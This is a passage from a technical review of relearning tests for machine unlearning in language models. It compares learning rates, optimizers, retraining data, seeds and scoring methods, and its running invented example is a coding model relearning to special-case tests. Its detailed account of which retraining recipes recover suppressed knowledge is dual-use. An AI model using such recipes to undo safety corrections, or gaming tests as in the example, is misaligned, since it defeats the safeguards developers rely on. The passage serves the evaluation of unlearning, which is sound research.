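An imperfect baseline gives a bound on the savings when the tester knows the direction of its error. In an invented example, a corrected coding model relearns to special-case tests in 40 steps. A comparison model with no practice on coding problems needs 100 steps, and one that has had all the practice but has also seen a few examples of the hack needs 48. If the correction did no damage, the true savings are between 8 and 60 steps. This range is wide, but it excludes zero, so the corrected model retains a trace of the hack. If the model that had seen the hack had needed only 35 steps, the range would run from −5 to 60, and the test would not show whether a trace remained.

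The same reasoning limits how much of the 88% result leakage could explain. In Xiao and colleagues' computer security test, retraining raised accuracy by 26.0 points after RMU and by 5.7 points after the new combination. If the retraining questions revealed test answers, both models could have learned from them. Leakage therefore explains about 6 points at most, unless the new combination also blocks this kind of learning. That leaves about 20 points of RMU's gain unexplained. Retraining may have produced part of this by repairing general damage, since RMU had cut general accuracy from 65.1% to 52.8%, but the most likely source of most of it is suppressed knowledge. The gap is also large for dates, where the gains were 31.4 and 5.0 points.

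Bounds are less useful for showing removal than for showing suppression. In the coding example, damage from the correction would slow the corrected model and could push the true savings above 60. The lower bound of 8 would still hold, because using an undamaged comparison model only makes it harder for the corrected model to come out faster. A tester can therefore establish suppression by giving the comparison model every advantage and finding that the corrected model is still faster. To establish removal, the tester has to rule out damage, resistance to fine-tuning and remaining traces that the retraining missed.

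A relearning test can miss knowledge that a model still holds, depending on which facts are used for retraining. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the model's weights. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports tests on a model that had unlearned two groups of facts in stages. Retraining on group A gave a recovery rate of 0.95 for group B, but retraining on B gave only 0.26 for A. Unless unlearning had removed more of A than of B, a tester who retrained only on B would have underestimated what the model still held.

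*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies the same one-sided rule to image classifiers. It compares their internal representations with the range measured across several retrained models, and draws a conclusion only when a result falls outside that range. Even good reference models vary in this way. When Yang and Yeung repeated their retraining independently, the change in how well the model predicted a given fact varied by at most 0.93 nats for nine facts in ten.

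The sceptics' case is strongest when errors of unknown size have opposite effects. If the comparison model lacks related practice and the correction has also damaged the corrected model, the tester can't tell whether B is too high or too low, so the measured savings are neither an upper nor a lower bound. This may usually be the case for a large model with an unknown training history.

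## How the relearning recipe changes the verdict

Even with a good comparison model, a tester still has to choose a retraining recipe: the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), the optimizer, the number of updates and the data. The same two models can relearn at the same speed under one recipe and at very different speeds under another.

Chen and colleagues showed this by changing one part of the recipe at a time. As in their test of a collapsed model, they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a tenth of the TOFU answers as the forget set, and a never-trained comparison model. The usual recipe was one pass over all 4,000 answers, forgotten and kept, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001.

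They scored the models by extraction strength. If an answer has n tokens, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model finishes the answer without a mistake, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

A model that needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.25 on it. The model scores 0 if it gets the last token wrong even after seeing all the others. A model's overall score is its average over the forgotten answers.

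### Learning rate

These are the scores of the never-trained model and of a model corrected with RMU:

| Learning rate | RMU model | Never-trained model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 0.035 | 0.060 | −0.025 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 | −0.015 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 | 0.393 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.103 | 0.508 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.135 | 0.223 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.025 |

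A tester using the lowest rate would see no sign that the RMU model still held the answers, but one using twice that rate would see overwhelming evidence that it did.

The difference disappears at both ends of the range. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the updates are too small for one pass to restore much, regardless of what the weights still hold. At 0.0001, the updates are so large that they damage both models, whose general scores fell from 0.581 and 0.593 to 0.445 and 0.446. A damaged model may be unable to finish an answer word for word even if it has relearned the fact.

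The RMU model also started 0.025 below the never-trained model, so comparing gains instead of final scores adds 0.025 to every difference. This hardly matters at middle rates, but it doubles the difference to 0.050 at the highest rate and changes it from −0.015 to 0.010 at the lowest.

The learning rate that best separates the two models depends on whether their gains are compared by difference or by ratio. The difference is largest at 0.00002, where the RMU model gained 0.576 and the never-trained model gained 0.043, a ratio of about 13. The ratio is largest at 0.00001, where the gains were 0.426 and 0.008, a ratio of about 53.

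The learning rate can also reverse a ranking of correction methods. After retraining at a rate of 0.000005, the RMU model had the lowest extraction strength of the three corrected models, at 0.047, compared with 0.095 for the pruned model and 0.104 for the NPO model. At 0.00001, the RMU model had the highest, at 0.461, while the other two scored 0.120 and 0.137. A developer who tested only at the lower rate would have chosen RMU, even though it was the easiest to undo at the higher rate.

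### More updates or larger ones

Chen and colleagues also kept the rate at 0.00001 and trained for longer. After ten passes, the RMU model reached 0.999, so it could complete almost every forgotten answer from the start. The never-trained model had nothing to remember, but it reached 0.365 by learning the answers from the retraining data. The gap was largest after five passes, when the RMU model scored 0.936 and the never-trained model scored 0.126.

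Ten passes at the usual learning rate gave very different results from one pass at ten times that rate, though in principle both could move the weights equally far. Each pair below gives the RMU model first and the never-trained model second.

| Rate × passes, relative to the usual recipe | One pass at a higher rate | More passes at the usual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.611 and 0.103 | 0.649 and 0.084 |
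| 5 | 0.358 and 0.135 | 0.936 and 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.134 and 0.109 | 0.999 and 0.365 |

Doubling the learning rate and doubling the training length had about the same effect. Training for ten times the usual length left the RMU model's general score at 0.587, whereas training at ten times the usual rate cut it to 0.445. A tester who wants a stronger test should therefore usually train for longer before raising the rate much further.

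The length of training also affects savings, because it determines which thresholds the models can reach. The pruned model reached an extraction strength of 0.12 after one pass, while the never-trained model needed about 4.6 passes (by straight-line interpolation between measurements), a saving of 78%. To reach 0.35, the pruned model needed about 5.4 passes and the never-trained model about 9.7, a saving of 45%. Both figures are correct, so a tester who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report whichever suited them.

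### The optimizer and what it remembers

Optimizers respond differently to the gradient, which gives the direction in which a weight should move and how strongly the error depends on it. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, multiplies the gradient g by the learning rate η. AdamW also divides by the gradient's recent size:

SGD: Δw = −ηg

AdamW: Δw ≈ −ηm / √v

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is about 1 or −1, so AdamW moves the weight by about η however small the gradient is. With SGD, a weight whose gradient is 0.001 moves by a thousandth of η. The same learning rate therefore produces very different updates in the two optimizers.

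Chen and colleagues compared five optimizers, all at a learning rate of 0.0001. Plain SGD recovered nothing from any model, and SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, did little better. Adafactor damaged the models, and the general scores of the RMU and never-trained models fell below 0.3. Adagrad separated those two models clearly, with the RMU model at 0.597 and the never-trained model at 0.083, and left their general scores intact.

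The researchers conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a learning rate of 0.0001 was already damaging for AdamW and was probably far too low for SGD. The differences may come mostly from the size of the updates.

A rough calculation supports this for Adagrad, which divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its updates shrink over time. With steady gradients and a learning rate of η, T updates move a weight by about 2η√T under Adagrad and by ηT under AdamW. One pass over 4,000 answers in batches of 32 takes 125 updates, so Adagrad at a learning rate of 0.0001 would move the weights about as far as AdamW at 0.000018. AdamW's results at 0.00002 were similar, at 0.611 and 0.103.

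The optimizer's state, the averages m and v, can carry the effects of earlier training into the relearning test. Suppose the correction produced gradients ten times as large as those in relearning. If the tester keeps the old optimizer state, v starts about 100 times too high. With a common setting, v keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update. After 100 updates, about 90% of the excess remains, and the weights still move at about a tenth of their normal speed. This alone could make a corrected model seem to resist relearning.

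*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used a setting that keeps only 95%. With that setting, the weights in the same example would be moving at about four-fifths of normal speed after 100 updates. It is simpler to give both models a fresh optimizer, as Zhou did in the experiment with invented facts.

But on its first update, a fresh AdamW optimizer divides each gradient by its own size, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is mostly noise. Researchers therefore often begin with a warm-up, raising the rate from near zero. Xu and colleagues warm up over the first 10% of training, and Ataee and Triantafillou over the first 3%.

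Because warm-up is a share of the planned length, that length affects even the earliest results. With a 10% warm-up, a test planned for 50 updates reaches its full learning rate at update 5, when a test planned for 500 is at only a tenth of its full rate. A behaviour that returns within ten updates in the first test may take much longer in the second, even with the same model and peak rate. A fresh start can also account for much of the measured relearning time, as it did in Marosi and Antal's chess experiment.

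### Which learning rate to report

A tester can give both models one shared rate, find the best rate for each, or look for the worst case over a grid of settings. Applied to Chen and colleagues' results, these policies give quite different numbers:

| Policy | RMU model | Never-trained model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared rate of 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 | −0.015 |
| Shared rate of 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 | 0.393 |
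| Best of five rates for each model | 0.611 | 0.135 | 0.476 |
| Worst case over rates and lengths | 0.999 | 0.365 | 0.634 |

Training both models at the same learning rate shows how they respond to identical treatment, and it keeps the comparison simple because only the starting weights differ. However, the chosen rate may be uninformative or suit one model better than the other.

Ataee and Triantafillou defend this policy. They retrained all their unlearned models at a learning rate of 0.00001, with about 65 updates on 50 documents. Other researchers had usually seen knowledge return at rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. Ataee and Triantafillou chose the low end because a relearning test is supposed to require little training. They accept that stronger retraining would recover more from every model, and claim only to rank the models. But the ranking can change too, as the RMU model's move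 from lowest to highest shows. Their recipe could at least detect retained knowledge, since it produced gains in several versions of Llama.

A shared learning rate is especially hard to interpret across different training methods. Ataee and Triantafillou used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that LoRA brings back forgotten answers faster than training all the weights, and suggests that this is because it changes so few parameters. However, the LoRA runs used a rate of 0.0001, fifty times the 0.000002 used in the full runs, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA itself or the higher rate made relearning faster.

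Choosing the best rate for each model shows how much a competent person could bring back from it on a fixed budget. *TamperBench* (2026) sweeps the settings separately for each model and type of retraining, and Deeb and Roger took the best of six rates. This avoids penalising a model that needs a different rate, but it selects lucky results. If the rates are equally good and their results vary independently, the best result averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean with five rates and 1.54 with ten. A tester who tries ten rates on the corrected model and only one on the control will therefore exaggerate the corrected model's advantage. Both models should get the same number of tries, and the tester should choose the rates using different items from those in the final test.

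The worst case over a grid is the strongest return that any tried combination of settings produces. A developer needs to know this before releasing a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model however they like. It is weaker evidence that the corrected model remembers the target, because any capable model will learn the target with enough training. The 0.999 is more informative when compared with the never-trained model's 0.365. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by searching the same ten learning rates for the oracle as for the corrected model.

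A grid of relearning recipes also leaves other recipes untested. *Deep Ignorance* compares how long earlier researchers retrained models with tamper-resistant safeguards, and warns that differences in batch size, text length and other settings make such comparisons difficult. Its figures give the length of each full training run, so they can't show how soon a safeguard failed.

Some researchers average over learning rates instead. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, tested whether an image classifier had once known a class by counting the updates it took to learn that class. The learning rate made this count unstable, so they averaged it over several rates. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to one badly chosen rate, but rates that don't separate the models shrink the average difference. Suppose a corrected model needs 40 updates at one rate and its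 control needs 100, while at two other rates both reach the limit of 100 without learning. The difference is 60 updates at the first rate but averages only 20 across all three.

### Seeds

Even a fixed recipe can give different results from one run to the next, because the random seed changes things such as the order of the training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the same ordinary instructions for four epochs with different seeds. Its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This was the most extreme case, and random choices in generating the answers added to the difference. But a tester who does only one run per model can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

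Chen and colleagues used a single seed throughout. The difference of 0.393 between the RMU and never-trained models is probably far too large to be due to the seed. The pruned model's lead over the never-trained model at the same rate, 0.120 against 0.068, could more easily be due to the seed.

Repeating the whole comparison with several seeds gives a better estimate. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two versions of one unlearning method over three training seeds. Every model received the same 64 updates on 40 of the 400 forgotten answers. The researchers measured recovery after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates and averaged the results on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). The newer version lowered the average by 0.101, with a standard deviation of 0.032 across seeds, and recovery was lower with every seed.

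### Training on the target

A tester can retrain on the target itself, on related items, on harmless material, or on a mixture. Every model will eventually learn the target if retrained on it directly, so only a difference in speed is informative. Retraining on harmless material should teach nothing about the target to a model that was never trained on it, so any clear return of the target in the corrected model is evidence that a trace remained. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the retraining data not be enough to teach a model the forgotten material. It criticises an earlier experiment that retrained models on the first three Harry Potter books, because the books directly answered some of the test questions.

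Training on the target can work too fast to distinguish anything. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* describes small networks that had learned one secret sentence, and several edits to suppress it. The researchers then trained on the secret and counted the updates until its probability exceeded 90%:

| Edited part of the network | Updates needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix | 1 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
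| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Embeddings | 2 |

Relearning took between one and three updates in every case. In a separate experiment, erasing the embeddings of the secret's tokens was the only intervention that also reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, yet editing the embeddings did not change the number of updates here. The test did not include a never-trained network, which would have shown whether three updates are enough to teach the secret from scratch.

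The test that trained on background text without the secret did include a randomly initialised network. Over 50 updates, the secret's probability stayed below 0.016 in that network and below 0.0026 in the edited one, so this test could not separate them either. A lower learning rate would probably have made direct training more useful by spreading the results over more updates.

### Mixing forgotten and kept material

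Chen and colleagues compared different retraining data at the usual rate, with one pass over each set:

| Retraining data | RMU model | Never-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept answers only | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Forgotten answers only | 0.038 | 0.066 |
| Paraphrases of forgotten answers | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| Equal parts forgotten and kept | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| All forgotten and kept answers | 0.461 | 0.068 |

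Only the full mixture shows a large difference, but the sets differ in size as well as content. One pass over the 400 forgotten answers gives a tenth as many updates as one pass over all 4,000, which may be too few to reveal a difference. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, since the 3,600 kept answers had almost as little effect. The result for paraphrases is harder to interpret because extraction strength requires the original wording, so a model could relearn a fact from a paraphrase and still score badly.

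The researchers suggest why training on kept answers may miss suppressed knowledge. In a simple layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on kept material doesn't change a weight whose input is active on forgotten material but inactive on kept material. An edit to such a weight would survive this training, then be reversed when forgotten answers are added to the training data.

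With a larger, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whether a tester sees any difference between the RMU model and the never-trained model depends only on the choice of relearning data. After one pass over the forgotten answers, both scored 0.075. After one pass over all the answers, the RMU model scored 0.810, while the never-trained model again scored 0.075.

The result also varies between models corrected by the same method. A different RMU version of the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.420 after one pass over the forgotten answers, compared with 0.038 for the version in the table. So a type of data that fails on one corrected model may work well on another.

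Xu and colleagues made each retraining set the same size as the forget set. Training on the forgotten material restored performance faster than training on kept or unrelated material. Matching the sizes makes the comparison of data types fairer, but the forgotten material can also teach a model that never saw it, so part of its lead may come from the model learning it anew rather than recovering it.

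Relearning from the retain set alone can be very effective in other settings. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that image classifiers got about 50% of the forgotten images right after unlearning. Training on the retain set, with none of the forgotten images, raised this to nearly 100%.

The right learning rate also depends on the data, so a rate that works for one kind of data may not work for another. *Erase or Hide?* reports that retraining on harmful data damaged unlearning most at rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001, while the range for harmless data was ten times lower.

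The format of the relearning data also affects the verdict. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* reports that in models that had unlearned in stages, training on ordinary text recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than training on multiple-choice questions. It did not find this difference with standard unlearning. A format that works on a model with one kind of correction may therefore not reveal what another kind has suppressed.

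### Sentence form and topic

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that harmless data bring back forgotten material more strongly when they are closer to it in topic. Models that had unlearned Harry Potter recovered the most after retraining on passages about Harry Potter, less after passages about wizards and magic in general, and the least after Lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like filler text.

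*Rethinking Benign Relearning* explains why this result may be misleading. The datasets had different sizes and BLUR trained for one pass over each, so some models received more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the last update was not always the best. When the researchers gave every dataset the same number of updates and took the best result, related topics lost most of their advantage. In the Harry Potter test, Lorem ipsum did about as well as the passages about Harry Potter.

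They then compared topic with sentence form directly, using TOFU. The target was a set of questions that give an author's birthplace and birth date and ask for the author's full name. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the target questions. To measure similarity of form, the researchers counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one text into another:

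similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors. Training on the questions about other authors' names also brought back more of the forgotten names after each of three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while training on the same authors recovered nothing, even though the questions and answers about those authors often contain the forgotten names.

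The researchers gave a never-trained model the same two retraining sets as the corrected models and tested it after 11, 23, 35 and 47 updates. It never produced a target name, so the names that returned in the corrected models must have come from something that unlearning had left behind.

The suggested mechanism is that unlearning mainly suppresses the frame of the answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and affects the name itself less. Training on similar sentences would then restore the frame, and the name with it. Unlearning raised the error on the frame more than on the name, which supports this explanation. The researchers also rewrote the forget questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on this varied set, training on similar sentences no longer brought the names back.

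TOFU may exaggerate the effect because its questions follow unusually rigid patterns. The similarity measure is also crude, since it compares characters rather than grammar. On the Harry Potter data, the three sets scored between 0.18 and 0.19, too close together to explain much. Still, the TOFU experiment shows that a tester who chooses harmless data by topic alone could miss knowledge that data in the right form would bring back.

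### Checking that a setting is informative

Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no corrected model gained at least 0.10 in extraction strength. The eight remaining settings all use the full mixture of forgotten and kept answers. The rule excludes recipes that were too weak, but unlike a positive control, it would also exclude a good recipe if every correction had really removed the answers.

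Before testing the corrected model, the tester can check a setting on the positive control and the never-trained model:

- The positive control should start without showing the target and then recover it clearly.
- The never-trained model should recover much less in the same number of updates, or nothing if the data are harmless.
- Neither model's general performance should fall much during retraining.
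- The difference should be larger than the variation between seeds, and should also appear at neighbouring rates and lengths.

If both models reach the threshold within two or three updates, a lower learning rate may separate them. If neither makes progress toward it, the tester can train for longer, raise the learning rate or change the data. If the difference between the models is still growing at the edge of the grid of settings, the grid is too narrow.

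Choosing the setting this way keeps the corrected model's result from influencing the choice. If that model then relearns no faster than the never-trained one, the tester at least knows the recipe could have detected the kind of suppression in the positive control. Detecting other kinds may require a different recipe, so the tester should include positive controls whose developers hid the target in different ways.

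## Unequal starting scores, ceilings and chance variation

The learning curves of the corrected model and the never-trained model rarely start at the same score. The corrected model may start above the never-trained model or far below it. Even models matched on accuracy can start far apart on another measure. In *Compared to What?*, the right city had an average log-probability of about −33 and −36 in the two matched NPO versions of GPT-2, compared with −9 in the never-trained model, so the NPO versions had to improve much more to reach the same level.

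A model that starts with a higher score can look faster because it is already ahead, or slower because it has less left to gain. The result depends on how the tester turns each relearning curve into a number.

### Three summaries of one pair of curves

Let p(t) be a model's score after t updates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three common summaries are:

- **Absolute area:** A, the average height of the curve over the whole test
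- **Gain over the starting score:** A − p(0)
- **Share of headroom recovered:** (A − p(0)) / (1 − p(0)), the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible

In an invented example, a tester measures two models at the start, after 5 updates and after 10.

| | Corrected model | Never-trained model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After 5 updates | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
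| After 10 updates | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Absolute area | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gain over the start | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Share of headroom | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.175 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the corrected model an area of (0.60 + 2 × 0.86 + 0.96) / 4, or 0.82. The corrected model relearned more slowly than the never-trained model learned when measured by gain, but faster when measured by share of headroom.

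Point gains are comparable across starting scores if every update adds the same number of points, and shares of headroom are comparable if every update closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Neither condition holds in this example. The odds, p / (1 − p), roughly quadruple every five updates in both models, from 1.5 to 6 to 24 in one and from 0.25 to 1 to 4 in the other. A tester who measured gains in log-odds, as Zhou did, would conclude that the two models learn at the same speed.

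The choice of scale matters less when the corrected model starts lower and finishes higher than the comparison model, because it has then gained more on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

Teachers have measured learning as a share of headroom for decades. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, describes a class whose average rises from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19 points out of a possible 56, or 0.34. The measure reduces the penalty on students who start near the top, but it may not remove the effect of the starting score. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) notes that individual studies often find sizeable correlations between the measure and the starting score. According to *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019), some researchers call the measure biased, while others reply that students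 who start higher may also reason better. The same difficulty applies to corrected models, because those with higher starting scores may also have greater general ability.

Chance errors in the starting score also distort the measured gain. If a model happens to score too high at the start, its measured gain will be too low. When adjusting for starting levels, Zhou therefore measured them with different prompts from those used to measure the gains.

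### Relearning to sort bank messages

The three summaries also give conflicting results in real models. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, trained language models to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 classes, such as questions about the timing of a transfer. They then made the models unlearn four of the classes using SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model. Their never-trained models started from the same pretrained weights and learned the task without examples of those four classes.

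For the relearning test, Wu and Lim gave each model 1, 5 or 20 of the deleted examples per class. They used two adaptation seeds for each number of examples, for a total of six configurations per model. They measured the probability of the right class on 160 new messages at the start and after 1, 5, 10 and 25 updates. The table gives the starting probabilities and the range of differences between the corrected and the never-trained model across the six configurations.

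| Model | Start, corrected and never-trained | Difference in area | Difference in gain | Difference in share of headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.364 and 0.313 | 0.073 to 0.139 | 0.022 to 0.087 | 0.081 to 0.178 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.326 and 0.429 | 0.033 to 0.075 | 0.136 to 0.178 | 0.100 to 0.167 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.614 and 0.477 | 0.066 to 0.120 | −0.070 to −0.016 | 0.043 to 0.151 |

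Apertus-8B has the smallest advantage when measured by area and the largest when measured by gain. It started below its never-trained counterpart but still had a higher average over the test, so all three summary measures indicate faster relearning in every configuration.

In all six Qwen3.5-9B configurations, the corrected model gained less than the never-trained model but recovered a larger share of its headroom. The invented example shows the same pattern, even though its two models learned at the same speed. The Qwen3.5-9B results therefore don't establish faster relearning, although the areas alone would suggest it.

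The area also depends on when the tester measures. With Wu and Lim's schedule, the scores after 10 and 25 updates carry 70% of the weight, and most of the models were close to the ceiling by then. A shorter test would have given more weight to the updates where the curves were furthest apart.

In the first of two controls on the two smaller models, Wu and Lim relabelled examples of a class that the models had kept and trained the models on the new label, to test whether the corrected model had simply become quicker to learn anything. For Apertus-8B, the extra gain was about 0.18 larger on the forgotten classes than on the new label. For Qwen3.5-0.8B the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.03, so its small advantage may have nothing to do with the forgotten classes. The control is imperfect because a model starts near zero on the new label and has to replace a correct label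 it had already learned.

The second control compared performance on deleted training examples not used for relearning with performance on new examples of the same classes. Neither model clearly did better on the deleted examples, so the experiment gives no sign that anything Apertus-8B retained was a memory of particular messages.

### A never-trained model that starts above zero

The never-trained models in that table gave the right class a probability of 0.31 to 0.48 before seeing any examples of it. Wu and Lim traced much of this ability to the class names. A Qwen3.5-0.8B model never trained on a class still recognised 21% to 32% of that class's examples when the labels had meaningful names. Guessing among the 77 options would get about 1% right.

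They then trained new models with a fixed, meaningless code in place of each name and description. Models trained on every class still got 95% to 97% of the same examples right, so the codes did not prevent learning. The never-trained models got none right. On a second dataset with 150 kinds of request, switching to codes cut the never-trained models' accuracy from 51–78% to at most one right answer in 791.

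The score also depends on the list of options. One never-trained model recognised 27% of the examples when it chose among all 77 classes. With 12 options, the same model recognised 46% when the wrong ones were similar in meaning and 80% when they were random.

A never-trained baseline's starting score therefore depends on the labels and options, so a tester has to measure it with the same ones used in the relearning test. Suppose a corrected model recognises 25% of a forgotten class before relearning. A model that never saw the class would do about as well if the labels were meaningful names, but if they were codes, 25% would be strong evidence that some knowledge of the class remained. A score of 0% is consistent with removal if the labels are codes, but with meaningful names it suggests that the correction lowered the model's score below the never-trained level. Part of any fast relearning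 would then come from reversing that drop.

The kept data can also raise the starting score, as in Golatkar and colleagues' example of the face photographs. Yang and Yeung estimated this effect without retraining. They put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and measured how much worse the base model predicted each fact than a model that had learned the fact directly. They tested 25 cases in which the kept data implied the forgotten facts to varying degrees, and the estimate ranked them almost exactly as retraining did, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

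A corrected model can score below chance. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a rise from 10% to 40% is a gain of 30 points, but the first 15 only bring the model up to chance. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* treats any starting accuracy below 25% as 25%, which would reduce the gain in this example to 15 points.

### Thresholds that some runs never reach

Counting updates to a threshold favours the model with the higher starting score, as the area does. In every configuration, the corrected Qwen3.5-9B reached a probability of 0.8 by update 5, while the never-trained version took until update 10 or 25, although the corrected model had gained less. With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected model needed no updates because it started above that level.

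Some runs end before the model reaches the target score. With one example per class and the first adaptation seed, the corrected Qwen3.5-0.8B reached a score of 0.8 by update 5, but the never-trained version had not reached it when the test ended at update 25. Statisticians call such a run censored, because all the tester knows is that the model needs more than 25 updates. Dropping the run would remove one of the slowest learners and make the never-trained model look faster than it is. Recording it as 25 would also make the model look too fast, but by less.

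Zhou used the Kaplan–Meier median for facts still below the threshold after 64 updates. This method counts each unfinished run as below the threshold for as long as the tester followed it, and estimates the time by which half of the runs have reached the threshold. If fewer than half ever reach it, the tester can report only a lower bound on the median.

Items that a model already knows at the start need a rule too. Zhou gives them a time of zero, so a head start counts as faster learning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which tracks when models learn the identifiers of biomedical terms, instead censors the known terms at epoch 0, so they contribute nothing to the curve. In a relearning test, censoring would discard the items that the corrected model remembers best. Both rules are valid, but they measure different things, so the corrected model and the control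 must be scored with the same one.

Sparse measurements can also hide differences. In four of the six configurations, both versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B were first measured above 0.8 at update 10, although the corrected version's area was 0.08 to 0.10 higher. Wu and Lim did not measure between updates 5 and 10, so one version could have passed 0.8 almost five updates before the other.

### Test items and training seeds

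A published margin of error often shows only how much the score might change if the tester gave the same trained model different questions. Training the model again with another seed also changes the score, and adding questions doesn't reduce that variation.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the chance variation from the choice of test items with the variation between training runs that differed only in their seed. For a test of 1,000 items, the choice of items implied a margin of 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation between seeds was roughly twice as large.

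Wu and Lim found a larger difference between training seeds. They measured how far SimNPO moved each model's outputs towards those of its never-trained counterpart, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Apertus-8B scored 0.55 with one seed (interval 0.50 to 0.60) and 0.17 with another (0.10 to 0.23). Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.54 and 0.14. These intervals are narrow because they come from resampling the messages. When Wu and Lim resampled the four forgotten classes instead, the interval around 0.17 ran from −0.33 to 0.61.

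The relearning test used only the first of these training seeds. Apertus-8B's six positive results therefore come from six tests of one pair of trained models, and the same chance variation in training could have affected all of them. *Compared to What?* has a similar limitation, since its relearning test included only one never-trained run.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, worked out what repetition can achieve. If a tester trains I models and unlearns each of them J times, the variance of the average score is

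(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

The first term is the variance between trained models, and the second is the variance between unlearning runs on one model. Increasing J shrinks only the second term, so more unlearning runs cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only one trained model.

The researchers estimated both terms for image classifiers, using 75 training seeds with 10 unlearning seeds each. For UNSIR, one of the less stable methods, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 across training seeds and 22.9 across unlearning seeds. With these values, the mean accuracy would have a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points for one trained model with ten unlearning runs, and 2.5 points for ten trained models with one run each. The second design takes more compute, but often not much more when the target comes from fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues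 needed only about ten minutes to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU.

In a relearning test, relearning seeds take the place of J, and the same limit applies. Stronger corrections may need more training seeds. When Yu and colleagues repeated their unlearning with four seeds, the results stayed close for the first few steps and then spread steadily. Some of this spread is unavoidable. Zhou's equivalence limit failed because it was smaller than the distance between copies with the same history.

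### Fixing the summary in advance

A tester who chose the summary after seeing Qwen3.5-9B's curves could report faster relearning, slower relearning or a large head start. To prevent this, the tester has to choose the scale, the updates to measure, the threshold and the treatment of runs that never reach it before seeing the curves. Publishing the starting scores and the whole curves lets others check whether a different summary would change the sign of the result.

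Preliminary data can guide these choices. Zhou used the development facts to set the threshold at 90%, the highest value that at least 70% of those facts reached under both histories. This kept censoring low.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* also registered a prediction for a ceiling control, a model that should have had little reasoning left to regain. The control's accuracy was predicted to change by no more than 2 points during relearning, and it changed by at most 0.6. A rise of 10 points would have suggested that the retraining was teaching the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost.

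## Why larger models can look as if they remember more

Developers often train a model in several sizes and apply the same correction to each. If the largest version returns to special-casing tests in the fewest training steps, it may have kept more of that behaviour than the smaller versions did. But larger models also learn new behaviours in fewer steps, so the step counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

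### Larger models learn faster

A sample-efficient model learns a lot from little data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that larger models are significantly more sample-efficient. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they need fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach the same loss, or prediction error. Kaplan and colleagues fitted these curves:

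L ∝ N^(−0.076) and L ∝ D^(−0.095)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 16%, and increasing the training tokens tenfold lowers it by about 20%. These figures are for models trained from scratch on general text, so they don't measure how fast an already trained model learns one new behavior.

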